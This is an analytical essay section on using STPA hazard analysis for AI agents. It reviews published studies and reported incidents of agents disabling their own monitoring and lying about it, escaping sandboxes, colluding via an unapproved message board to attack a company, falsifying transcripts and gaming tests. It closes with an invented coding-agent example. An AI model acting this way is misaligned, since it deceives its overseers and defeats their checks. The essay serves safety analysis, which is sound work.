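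### Harel's checks during operation

Harel wants the system to keep checking, while it operates, that the assumptions behind its safety constraints still hold. Harel thinks better preparation at the design stage will not be enough, because people and software in modern systems keep adapting, and their actions combine in ways that analysts could not have listed as unsafe beforehand.

In the proposed extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), designers define a limited number of operating scenarios, such as takeoff or landing. For each scenario, they specify what state each component should be in and which actions it may take. During operation, the components share a record of the current scenario. The system blocks commands that don't fit it and raises an alarm if two components seem to be operating under different scenarios. If the system can't determine which scenario applies, it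 switches to a safe mode that permits only conservative actions.

One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit being used to direct an air strike, and the unit restarted with its own position as the target. Each part did what its designers intended, but the unit had gone back to navigation mode while its user was still directing an attack. A system that checked whether the mode fitted the task might have caught the mismatch.

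Harel supports the proposal by reinterpreting past accidents, including the Therac-25 overdoses and Air France 447, and says the proposal still needs formal development and testing. These accidents show that a mismatch between components can be dangerous, but not that designers would have defined the right scenarios beforehand. Defining those scenarios in advance poses much the same difficulty that Harel sees in listing unsafe control actions.

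Flight 96 is a hard test for the proposal. Harel would want a check that the door was locked before departure, and the DC-10 already had one, a warning light. The check failed because the light's switch gave a false reading, and Harel acknowledges that STPD does not solve the problem of defective sensors.

After the blowout, the aircraft would have matched no normal scenario, so the system would presumably have gone into its safe mode. The designers would have had to decide in advance whether full reverse thrust on one engine counted as a conservative action. It would be reckless on an undamaged aircraft, but blocking it here would have stopped the first officer from steering. Harel keeps a central role for human judgement when conditions are uncertain or equipment has failed, so the crew might be able to override the safe mode. In that case the landing would still have depended on what the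 pilots could think of and which controls still worked.

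## AI agents in published STPA analyses

Analysts who apply STPA to an AI system have to decide where it belongs in the control structure. If they model it as a controller, they list its control actions, as they would for a pilot. If they model it as part of the process that people control, they list none for it and analyze only the people's actions in the third step.

### AI as part of the controlled process

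*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. When someone asks for a dog-friendly trail near a town, a language model requests data from a trail website through the site's API (an interface that lets one program use another) and writes a reply. The paper treats the model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or make things up.

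The app had almost no controllers to analyse, so the analysts used STPA to design some. They then took one control action, changing the model's version or its prompts, through the third step of STPA. Data scientists perform this action, and it is unsafe when, for example, they upgrade the model too early, without thorough analysis or confirmation, which can destabilise the service. They might do so because they trust the new version and don't check how it works with the API.

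The worked example doesn't apply the third step to the model's own requests to the website. The model's mistakes appear earlier, as hazards such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. This omission matters little for an app that can only look up trails and write replies. Hong and colleagues don't discuss actions they might have left off the list. They are concerned with the amount of material, since 20 stakeholders led to 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with the help of GPT-4o.

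The analysis relies largely on monitoring to address the model's behaviour in service. An operator watches a dashboard of the system's performance. Because the operator might stop looking after too many notifications, the plan adds automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a monthly check-in with the operator. It has no step for comparing events with the hazard analysis, which an airline using Active STPA would do.

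*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) puts far more capable AI in the same position. Its general table lists four broad control actions, all taken by people: constrain the system's operation, deploy the AI, grant it access, and let it continue or use the kill switch.

The example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any that suggest a planned bombing. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats. They can upgrade the agent, change the terms it looks for, or add another screening of the chats it flags. In one unsafe control action, the human controller neither takes an inadequate agent out of operation nor modifies its algorithm.

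Everything the agent itself does wrong appears in the loss scenarios. The agent decides that a required term would cause too many false alarms and stops flagging it. It works out which chats the controllers will sample and follows instructions only for those. It also alters a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

"Flag a chat" would have been an obvious control action for this agent. If it were listed, an analyst could write "The agent does not flag a chat when the suspects are planning a bombing." But the list would still omit altering the conversation. Like a nurse's copied barcode, an altered conversation gives someone later in the process false information that looks normal.

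Barrett and colleagues' main contribution is a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA. The table links features of AI, such as deception or speed, to the part of the control loop each could disrupt. Harrington did much the same for managers and regulators. Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary and say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every path to a loss. They also leave out systems in which the AI is the controller, several agents interact, or an AI modifies its own training.

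They argue for using STPA partly because it already handles people, who, like AI, can be deceptive and whose reasoning is hard to observe. They add that AI may differ from people in kind, for example in its speed and the scale at which it could deceive.

### A coding agent with two control actions

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) do give a coding agent its own list in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They modelled a generic AI company whose staff use the agent on the company's own software, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. The agent controls the codebase, and an engineer and a safety and security team control the agent.

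| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security team | Kill instance; replace output with a trusted model's response |
| Software engineer | Kill instance; chat commands; change permissions |
| AI coding agent | Write code; execute shell commands |

Shell commands are the instructions someone types at a command line, so the last entry amounts to the vague label "run a command". The whole table of unsafe control actions has 22 entries, and six are the agent's. Only two of those concern shell commands:

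- The agent does not execute necessary shell commands when the task requires them.
- The agent executes shell commands that exceed the scope of its assigned task.

The second entry covers deleting a database, copying passwords and switching off a monitor, if nobody asked for them. In that respect it resembles "treatment when the patient needs none". Inverting the entry gives the constraint that the agent must stay within the scope of its task. This is really a responsibility. A reviewer could apply it to an act nobody had thought of, but would first have to decide what the scope was. For example, an engineer who types "fix the failing tests" has not said whether the agent may edit the tests.

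Carlucci and colleagues left the timing and duration columns for shell commands empty. An agent could easily delete the old copy of some data before checking the new one, or leave a program running after the task is over. Their own loss scenarios include programs that keep running after someone has killed the agent that started them. The columns may be empty because the label "execute shell commands" is so broad, and it is hard to think about when a command would be too early without a particular one in mind.

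Workarounds appear only in the fourth step. In one scenario, the agent finds a way around a restriction, which may introduce vulnerabilities or defeat a safety control. Carlucci and colleagues trace this scenario to two unsafe control actions: an engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate, and the agent does not run a command it needs. They don't trace it to the entry about exceeding the task's scope, for which they give only two kinds of cause, that the agent misunderstands how far the task extends or that it acts on information from the wrong context. Someone looking up the causes of that entry would therefore not find the workaround.

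This may be a side effect of how they condensed the scenarios. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios, the team verified them, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues say that language models can skew which scenarios people consider, and that readers should treat the types as candidates. They also say they kept the analysis abstract to make it manageable and covered only some of the unsafe control actions, and that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure.

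Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same company. One of them, STECA, looks for missing controllers and responsibilities in a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. In the published safety frameworks of AI companies, they found duties with no named owner, including maintaining the policy on what the AI may access and pausing the AI if confidence in it drops. Someone does, however, have the authority to deploy a model internally before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues treat the company as analysts treated managers, but leave the agent with its two broad commands.

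The other method was FRAM, Hollnagel's technique for analysing how ordinary work varies. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, so Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for the agent. It also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would break this second assumption, and Carlucci and colleagues say their FRAM results don't extend to that case.

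Several of those results are recommendations to monitor safeguards that weaken over time. A company would track how long it takes to intervene after an alert, how many exceptions to its permission rules have built up, and whether reviewers can keep pace with the code. These measures are close to Leveson's leading indicators. A rise in exceptions could be a sign that the company's controls are loosening, even if nobody knows what the agent will do with the extra access.

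### A complete table for an incomplete list

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model carries out STPA, and then had the tool analyse itself. The controllers are the language model, a set of automatic checks, a program that compares the results of different models, an "export gate" that blocks faulty reports, and an engineer on call. Between them they have these control actions:

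- generate losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints
- flag validation errors
- report disagreement between models
- override the export gate
- ingest an external system description
- distribute the report.

The language model's action is to generate the analysis, which covers anything it might write. Such a broad label matters less here than for the coding agent, because the model only writes text into a fixed structure, which other code then checks. One unsafe control action in the self-analysis is that "an analysis that failed validation was exported as if it had passed". Another entry, about a tampered system description that biases the analysis, is closer to a cause in the Handbook's terms.

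The tool creates four slots for every control action of every controller, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Tetteh and colleagues call this completeness by construction. But the model also writes the control structure, so it decides how many control actions there are, which is the number of slots divided by four. The table shows the results when four models, none of them recent, analysed the tool from the same description.

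| Model | Slots | Control actions | Governance principles found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 8 |

All four analyses were complete by the tool's definition, although one model listed about five times as many control actions as another. The last column counts safeguards that Tetteh and colleagues had derived for tools of this kind, such as logging every request to the model. The counts were higher for models that listed more control actions, but the team detected safeguards by searching for keywords and warns that a longer text will contain more keywords anyway.

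They don't discuss how to find control actions that a model leaves out, but the tool's rules require the model to state that its analysis is not exhaustive and that engineers may find further hazards.

The engineer on call can override the export gate by writing a justification, and the tool accepts any text that isn't blank. The override closely resembles the screen where clinicians had to sign off impossible tasks. An engineer in a hurry could type "reviewed" and send the report. The tool keeps the justification, so an auditor could find it later, but a table entry for a false justification would be easy to add.

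### Limiting what the agent can do

Analysts can also close the gap between the list and the agent's repertoire by narrowing the repertoire. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The team, which includes two of the trail app's analysts, left out general-purpose agents because their scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements.

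In Doshi and colleagues' example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email. Doshi and colleagues derive requirements directly from behaviour like this, without a table of unsafe control actions. An entry in STPA's usual form might read "The agent sends an email when the email contains information that is private from the recipient."

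They then turn the requirements into rules that code outside the agent could enforce by intercepting each use of a tool:

- Block an email that contains data private from its recipient.
- Require an email to every attendee after each change to an event.
- Allow the first such email without asking the user.
- Ask the user to confirm when it is unclear whether private information should go in.

With rules like these, the designers don't need to know why the agent would leak something. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using software that examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. When the rules were left out, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. The researchers had not yet built the code to enforce the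 rules on a real agent, and the rules depend on someone correctly labelling each piece of data as private or public.

Some rules would also conflict. The most cautious policy suggested blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list those events to find a clash, so it could not tell anyone that it had moved a meeting.

Even with only three tools, the agent can do some things the analysis doesn't list, because "send an email" is a broad action. For example, the agent could email a colleague and ask them to cancel a different meeting. The first rule would allow this email because it contains nothing private. An analyst could block it with a rule that limits emails to notices of a change, perhaps with a fixed template, which Doshi and colleagues mention as an option.

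The coding agent's company has a looser version of this arrangement. Carlucci and colleagues assume that the agent can freely run commands with approved prefixes, and that a person must normally approve any others. This divides "execute shell commands" into commands that somebody has considered and all others. It works only as well as the approved list, since an approved command that runs a script can do whatever the script contains.

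### Options that nobody can list in advance

Engineers faced a similar problem before current AI agents existed, in self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running to cope with changes in themselves or their surroundings. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), the analyst first classifies each adaptation by how much anyone can know about its safety beforehand.

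| Type | What the designers know |
|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function |
| I | The system chooses from a fixed set of options, all safe in any conditions |
| II | The system chooses from a fixed set, but each option is safe only in certain conditions |
| III | The designers can't define the options in advance, or can't show that they are safe |

UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle, is a Type III system. When one of its sensors slows down, its software generates new combinations of speed and sensor settings and checks them by calculation before using one. Diemert and Weber list the steps by which the software proposes, selects and applies a new combination, rather than trying to list the combinations themselves. One unsafe control action is proposing a speed too high for the sensors when a sensor's data collection rate has changed. For Type III systems,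 analysts must also ask what would happen if the system switched to a safe fallback too late or not at all.

A broad action works well here because the software varies only a few known quantities. It can produce combinations that nobody foresaw, but an analyst can say which ones would be dangerous without seeing each one. The calendar agent's changes to events are a little similar, since an event has a time, a place and a list of attendees. Shell commands have no such small set of quantities. A company could still borrow the idea of checking each proposed action and having a fallback ready, but it would need a way to judge very different kinds of commands.

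Diemert and Weber cite Stringfellow and France for extending STPA to human and organisational factors, but don't use either method. In the later analyses of language models, Hong and colleagues and Tetteh and colleagues cite neither author, while Barrett and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues don't mention them when explaining STPA.

This looks like a missed opportunity, at least for the fourth step. Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent may exceed its task because it has misunderstood the scope. An analyst using France's questions would also ask what the agent believed about its task, its permissions and the restriction in its way, and where each belief came from. An agent that treats a blocked command as a technical fault needs a different remedy from one that recognises a deliberate restriction and bypasses it.

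### People and agents acting together

All the analyses so far consider one control action at a time. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to teams of people and machines in which authority can pass between members, and members may join or leave during the work. It sorts 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more of these complications than those already flying, though the sample was not meant to be representative.

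In one of their examples, a person supervises a fleet of drones and approves courses of action that software proposes. One unsafe control action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer fulfils the mission's objectives. They say this happens because the software revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. An engineer who has to approve a coding agent's commands could end up in the same position. One of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues list is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem.

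Kopeikin and colleagues also have analysts look for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each take the same two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, because each controller either takes or doesn't take each action. With three controllers and three actions there are 2⁹ = 512, so the researchers developed an algorithm to manage the growth and automate part of the search. Further entries deal with the order of actions, such as one controller starting an action before another has finished a different action.

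This partly answers Monkhouse and Ward's objection about shared control of a car, because the analyst can record the combination of the driver's and the lane-keeping system's inputs as unsafe. But the combinations show only whether each controller acts, not how strong its input is.

For the coding agent, an analyst could use the entries about order to write "The agent starts deleting the old files before the engineer has finished the backup." Carlucci and colleagues' table lacks this kind of timing error. But the method can only combine actions already on the list, so the analyst would first have to split "delete files" out of "execute shell commands".

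## What the conventions depend on in human work, and whether AI agents have it

In nearly all the cases so far, the analysts listed far fewer actions than the controller could take. They drew up their lists in different ways, and unlisted actions ended up in different places.

| Controller | Analysis | How the analysts listed its actions | Where unlisted acts went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew using wheel brakes | STPA Handbook | Five actions, derived from four responsibilities | Mostly nowhere, though a foreseen override could become a responsibility |
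| Pilot in a stall | France | Commands the cockpit controls allow, such as pitch | Explanations of why a command seemed right |
| Driver of a self-parking car | Green and colleagues | The car's ordinary controls, plus switching the feature on and off | Scenarios, under the driver's goals and alternative actions |
| Clinician using alert software | Thomas and colleagues | Five broad actions, such as providing treatment | Mostly scenarios |
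| FAA approving a drone | Stringfellow | A few actions, checked against responsibilities | The responsibilities |
| Airline crew in service | Silva Castilho | The existing STPA | Flight data and staff reports, which analysts use to correct the STPA |
| Crew of flight 96 | Thomas | No list, since the slides only tell the story | Nowhere, because a rescue prevents the loss |
| Coding agent | Carlucci and colleagues | Two actions, writing code and executing shell commands | Scenarios |

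The table contains four conventions: short lists of broad actions, scenarios that explain what the list leaves out, responsibilities, and monitoring for departures. All four rely on facts about people and workplaces that analysts seldom write down, because they can usually take them for granted in human work.

### A cockpit and a command line

In a later set of slides, Thomas (2020) lists pitch, throttle and roll as control actions for the pilot flying, and ends the list with "Etc." Anyone who knows the aircraft can fill in the rest, because a cockpit has a fixed number of levers and switches, each designed for a purpose. The crew of Air France 447 could misuse the control stick, but they couldn't give the aircraft a command that the cockpit had no control for.

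A hospital ward restricts people much less. A nurse can stick a patient's barcode on a doorjamb, which nobody designed as part of the medication system. That helps explain why a list of four nursing actions fully covered only 7 of the 15 barcode workarounds. Short lists work best where the equipment limits what people can do, and a command line puts very few limits on an agent.

However, a company can take a tool away from an agent completely, while a hospital can't stop a nurse from using their hands. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask first. If a rule denies a whole tool, the model never sees it. The software around the model enforces the rules, so they hold whatever the model has concluded about its task. For an agent with a few narrow tools, analysts could write a list nearly as complete as the one for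 the brake computer.

Adding a command line undoes much of this. In Anthropic's example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends changes to a project's shared copy, doesn't match the same command with an extra option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A company may also restrict the agent's web tool to one approved site, but an agent with a command line has other ways to reach the internet. According to slides from UT Austin, the rules also don't constrain what a program does once a command has started it.

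A sandbox restores some of the limit. It is a closed-off environment in which the operating system controls which files and network addresses a program can reach. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the sandbox covers each command and every program it starts, regardless of what the command does. An analyst can therefore list the files and network addresses that any command could reach, even without a list of all possible commands.

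The sandbox also has gaps. It doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs separate rules. Anthropic also notes that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, although a company can change that setting.

A capable agent may also escape its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to the company's chat tool. The instructions for participants in its benchmark were to publish results on a public website, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to do so. An analyst who relies on a sandbox should therefore record as an assumption that it will contain the agent, and have someone keep testing that assumption.

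### Explaining what an agent did

Analysts can write good scenarios about people partly because they know from experience what it is like to be tired or in a hurry, and they can ask a nurse why the alarm was off. They can also usually assume that a pilot wants to land safely, because the pilot is on board. That assumption rules out many scenarios, although the Germanwings co-pilot, who crashed his plane deliberately, was an exception.

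An agent has no life or career at risk, so analysts have less reason to rule out any action than they do with a human operator. In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of those went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

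The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an accidentally impossible task. They still tried to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the tests were scored.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, so no analyst would have listed "send a message to another agent" as an action or drawn arrows between them in the control structure. But one agent became a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. When an unlisted action lets one agent direct hundreds of others, the analysis is missing a controller as well as an action.

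France's questions work quite well on this incident in hindsight. Within hours the agents found a way to get correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had a false belief about how a system behaves, like a driver's belief that parking assist will brake. This explains why they went to so much effort when they could have just submitted their answers.

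It doesn't explain why the agents joined the attack, because they recognised that the attack was outside their task. To explain that, an analyst would need the last step of France's method, which covers people who know the facts and still act unsafely. Human motives are only a partial guide. Students cheat on impossible exams too, but some of these agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

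Analysts can read the reasoning an agent wrote at the time of the act, a source they lack for people. This source may be becoming less informative, though. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests indicate that this model is more likely than an earlier one to respect safety restrictions, but that a monitor can learn less from its reasoning.

### Responsibilities without a licence

"The project manager must ensure that the project deals with its serious risks" is vague, but training, procedures and colleagues help a manager work out what it means in practice. A manager who ignores it may lose the job, and a pilot or doctor who ignores a similar requirement can lose a licence as well.

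An agent's training gives it some, and often much, of this background. In October 2026, however, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match the one it was copying, then told the user it had not.

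*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agent in the second case already had an instruction never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent (another agent working under its direction), it softened this to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents then took those words as permission to drop the monitor.

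The engineering company in the STPA Handbook is required to encourage "appropriate" risk-taking, and a good engineer would probably interpret that sensibly. The agents' mistake was to judge what was appropriate from the reference code, without considering what the monitor was for. People do this too, as when clinicians dismiss alerts to get through their work. But most engineers would see that an instruction not to post in a chat has nothing to do with security alerts.

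In both cases, the agents used an ordinary ability to change code. "Write code" covers what they did, just as "treatment" covers a needless amputation, but the phrase wouldn't prompt an analyst to think of it. Like the nurse who mutes an alarm, the agents changed what information reached someone else, so an analyst is more likely to find what they did in STPA's fourth step.

The nearest thing an agent has to a licence is a test that its model must pass. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block GPT-6 Astra and similar models from internal use. Even so, the agent that removed its monitor in October was an Astra agent. Human licences don't prevent every error either, but they also give the holder something to lose.

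Legal accountability therefore has to apply to the people and companies that run the agent. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told the magazine that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. An analyst can still write a responsibility for an agent, which may help reviewers recognise a bad act. But someone who could face consequences should also be responsible for making sure the agent meets it.

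### Logs, reports and new models

Airlines can monitor pilots' departures from procedure only if those departures leave a trace, and agents leave far more traces than pilots do. A company can record an agent's every command and file change and, unlike an airline, much of the reasoning behind them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. An analyst looking for examples of acts missing from an analysis could start there.

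Someone still has to read the records. The investigators of the July incident had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Hospitals have a similar problem with far less data. MIT's summary of the Veterans Affairs study lists unused or delayed feedback as one of seven systemic weaknesses.

An agent may also be able to alter its own record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. A company can make this harder by keeping logs where the agent can't reach them. The company also needs to record any work the agent starts. Zorz reports that OpenAI found several cases in which an agent under monitoring launched other work with the monitoring turned off.

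Monitoring coverage varies even within one company's products. OpenAI offers monitoring to businesses that build agents on its models, but depending on how a business connects to the model, the system may stop the agent, only send an alert, or not monitor it at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers should keep for investigators, which would at least help after an incident.

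People often act slowly enough for supervisors to step in. Nurses' habits can take months to spread through a hospital, though the Moscow crew had only about half a minute, which was too little. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that the system works asynchronously, so an agent may have finished an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. When nobody can reverse an action, such as sending private data to a stranger, the check has to come before it. OpenAI advises human approval for consequential actions.

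AI agents don't always act too fast for a person to intervene. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents in the July incident developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had been using the message board for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, which gave a person enough time to step in.

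Airlines also rely on crews to report what the recorders miss. AI agents do this inconsistently. In October, one told the researcher only that it had sent no messages and didn't mention the suppressed alerts, and the other gave a false answer to a direct question. METR's catalogue includes 25 incidents in which an agent both went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way. But OpenAI also describes an agent that told the user it was getting around a security scanner. A company should use such admissions, but it can't conclude from an agent's silence that nothing happened.

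Finally, monitoring depends on people's skills and habits changing slowly, so that analysts can still learn something about this year's pilots from last year's flight data. An agent's behaviour can change as soon as the company replaces the model. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while the newer one often kept trying to get out. Analysts who had watched only the earlier models would have had no record of such attempts.

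Between updates, an agent may behave more consistently than a person, because the model stays the same and doesn't get tired. However, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which somewhat resembles fatigue. Training the model specifically to remember them helped.

OpenAI's response to that model's failures resembles Active STPA. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

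In one of those misses, many programs had frozen, so the agent issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out before doing anything. Under STPA's worst-case rule, an analyst would not treat the timeout as a reason to call the miss minor.

### Many copies, and many trials

Hospitals ask a second nurse to check high-risk drugs because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each nurse misses one wrong drug in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten when they always miss the same ones.

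Human errors are never fully independent. Pilots learn from the same manuals, and nurses copy each other's workarounds. Copies of one model have much more in common, so a company that uses one copy to check another may get little protection. In October's second case, the agent and its subagent shared a misreading. In the first case, the subagent correctly warned against silencing the alerts, but carried out the order when the main agent changed its mind.

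The July incident is harder to interpret. The agents ran on several models, and most of the tens of thousands never used the message board, perhaps because they didn't come across it. Those that used it influenced one another, so we can't tell how many would have gone wrong alone. They also divided up the work, which is different from all making the same error. At least one agent, quoted in the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

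The main consequence for an STPA analyst is that one entry in the analysis may describe a thousand simultaneous acts. "The agent sends a request to an outside company" might be harmless when one agent does it but overwhelm the company when every copy does it at once. Analysts seldom have to consider this for nurses or pilots.

The same similarity makes agents much easier to test. A company can put an agent in the same situation again and again, with no memory of the previous attempts. If the agent does something with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

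1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI agent does something once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 trials give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and 3,000 trials give a 95% chance. A nurse could not repeat the same night shift 3,000 times. But even rare behaviour matters, because a company that then uses the agent 100,000 times should expect the act about 100 times.

Analysts can also test an agent to find acts they had not thought of and add them to the list, an option that analyses of people lack. OpenAI plans to rerun the October agents from the same point, which may show how often they would have made the same choice.

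The trials show only what happens in the situations someone sets up. OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and test conditions never perfectly match real use. Its replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because it could not rebuild the situations exactly.

### A coding agent under the four conventions

Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent a command line and a repository, which holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. The engineer tells the agent to get the failing tests to pass before Friday's release. The agent then does four things that the engineer would not have wanted:

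1. It changes a test so that the test accepts a wrong answer.
2. It pushes its changes to the shared copy before the engineer has reviewed them.
3. It removes a security alert from the release script because the alert slows down the tests.
4. It leaves a note in the repository telling other agents how to do the same.

In this invented example, the analysts have listed four control actions: edit code, edit tests, run commands and push changes. They have also made the agent responsible for not weakening any of the project's checks. The table shows how each convention would deal with the four acts, the third of which resembles what OpenAI reported in October.

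| Act | Short list | Scenarios | Responsibility | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes the test | Caught: edits a test when the code is at fault | The agent treats passing tests as the whole goal | Covered, but some tests really are wrong | Visible in the record of changes |
| 2. Pushes too early | Caught: pushes before the review | The agent takes the deadline as permission | Covered, since review is a check | Visible once it has happened |
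| 3. Removes the alert | Missed | Found by asking why a security problem might go unnoticed | Covered | Visible if someone reads the change to the script |
| 4. Leaves the note | Missed | Found by asking where another agent got its false belief | Covered, since the note encourages others to weaken checks | Visible, unless the note is somewhere else |

The list is fairly useful here because the analysts separated tests from other code. Carlucci and colleagues' two broad labels would have helped much less. But even with the longer list, an analyst would probably miss the removal of the alert. Removing it counts as editing code, but an analyst who goes through the four columns for "edit code" is more likely to think of bugs.

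The scenarios can cover all four acts if the analyst asks the right questions. They also suggest different remedies. If the agent took the deadline as permission, the engineer could say that the release can wait, but that would not help if the agent's only aim was to make the tests pass.

Although the responsibility covers everything, it doesn't prevent anything by itself. It is also open to interpretation, because a test may be out of date, in which case the engineer wants it changed. An agent that has spent hours on a failing test might be too quick to conclude that the test is out of date.

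The engineer can monitor the first three acts by reading the repository's history. This works well for ten changes a day but badly for a thousand, particularly if a copy of the same agent does the reading.

The company could also limit the agent from outside. The server that holds the shared copy can refuse any change that an engineer hasn't approved. This stops the early push however the agent words the command, which a rule against "git push" would not. It also gives the engineer a chance to notice the altered test and the missing alert. But an engineer in a hurry may approve the changes without looking, as some nurses confirm a colleague's drug without checking it.

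Finally, the company could run the task 1,000 times on a copy of the repository and see which files the agent changes. If it often edits the release script, the analysts can add "edit the release script" to the list even if they had not thought of it themselves. They would need to repeat the runs for each new model. They would also need several agents working in the same repository, because a note to other agents has no effect if no other agent is there to read it.
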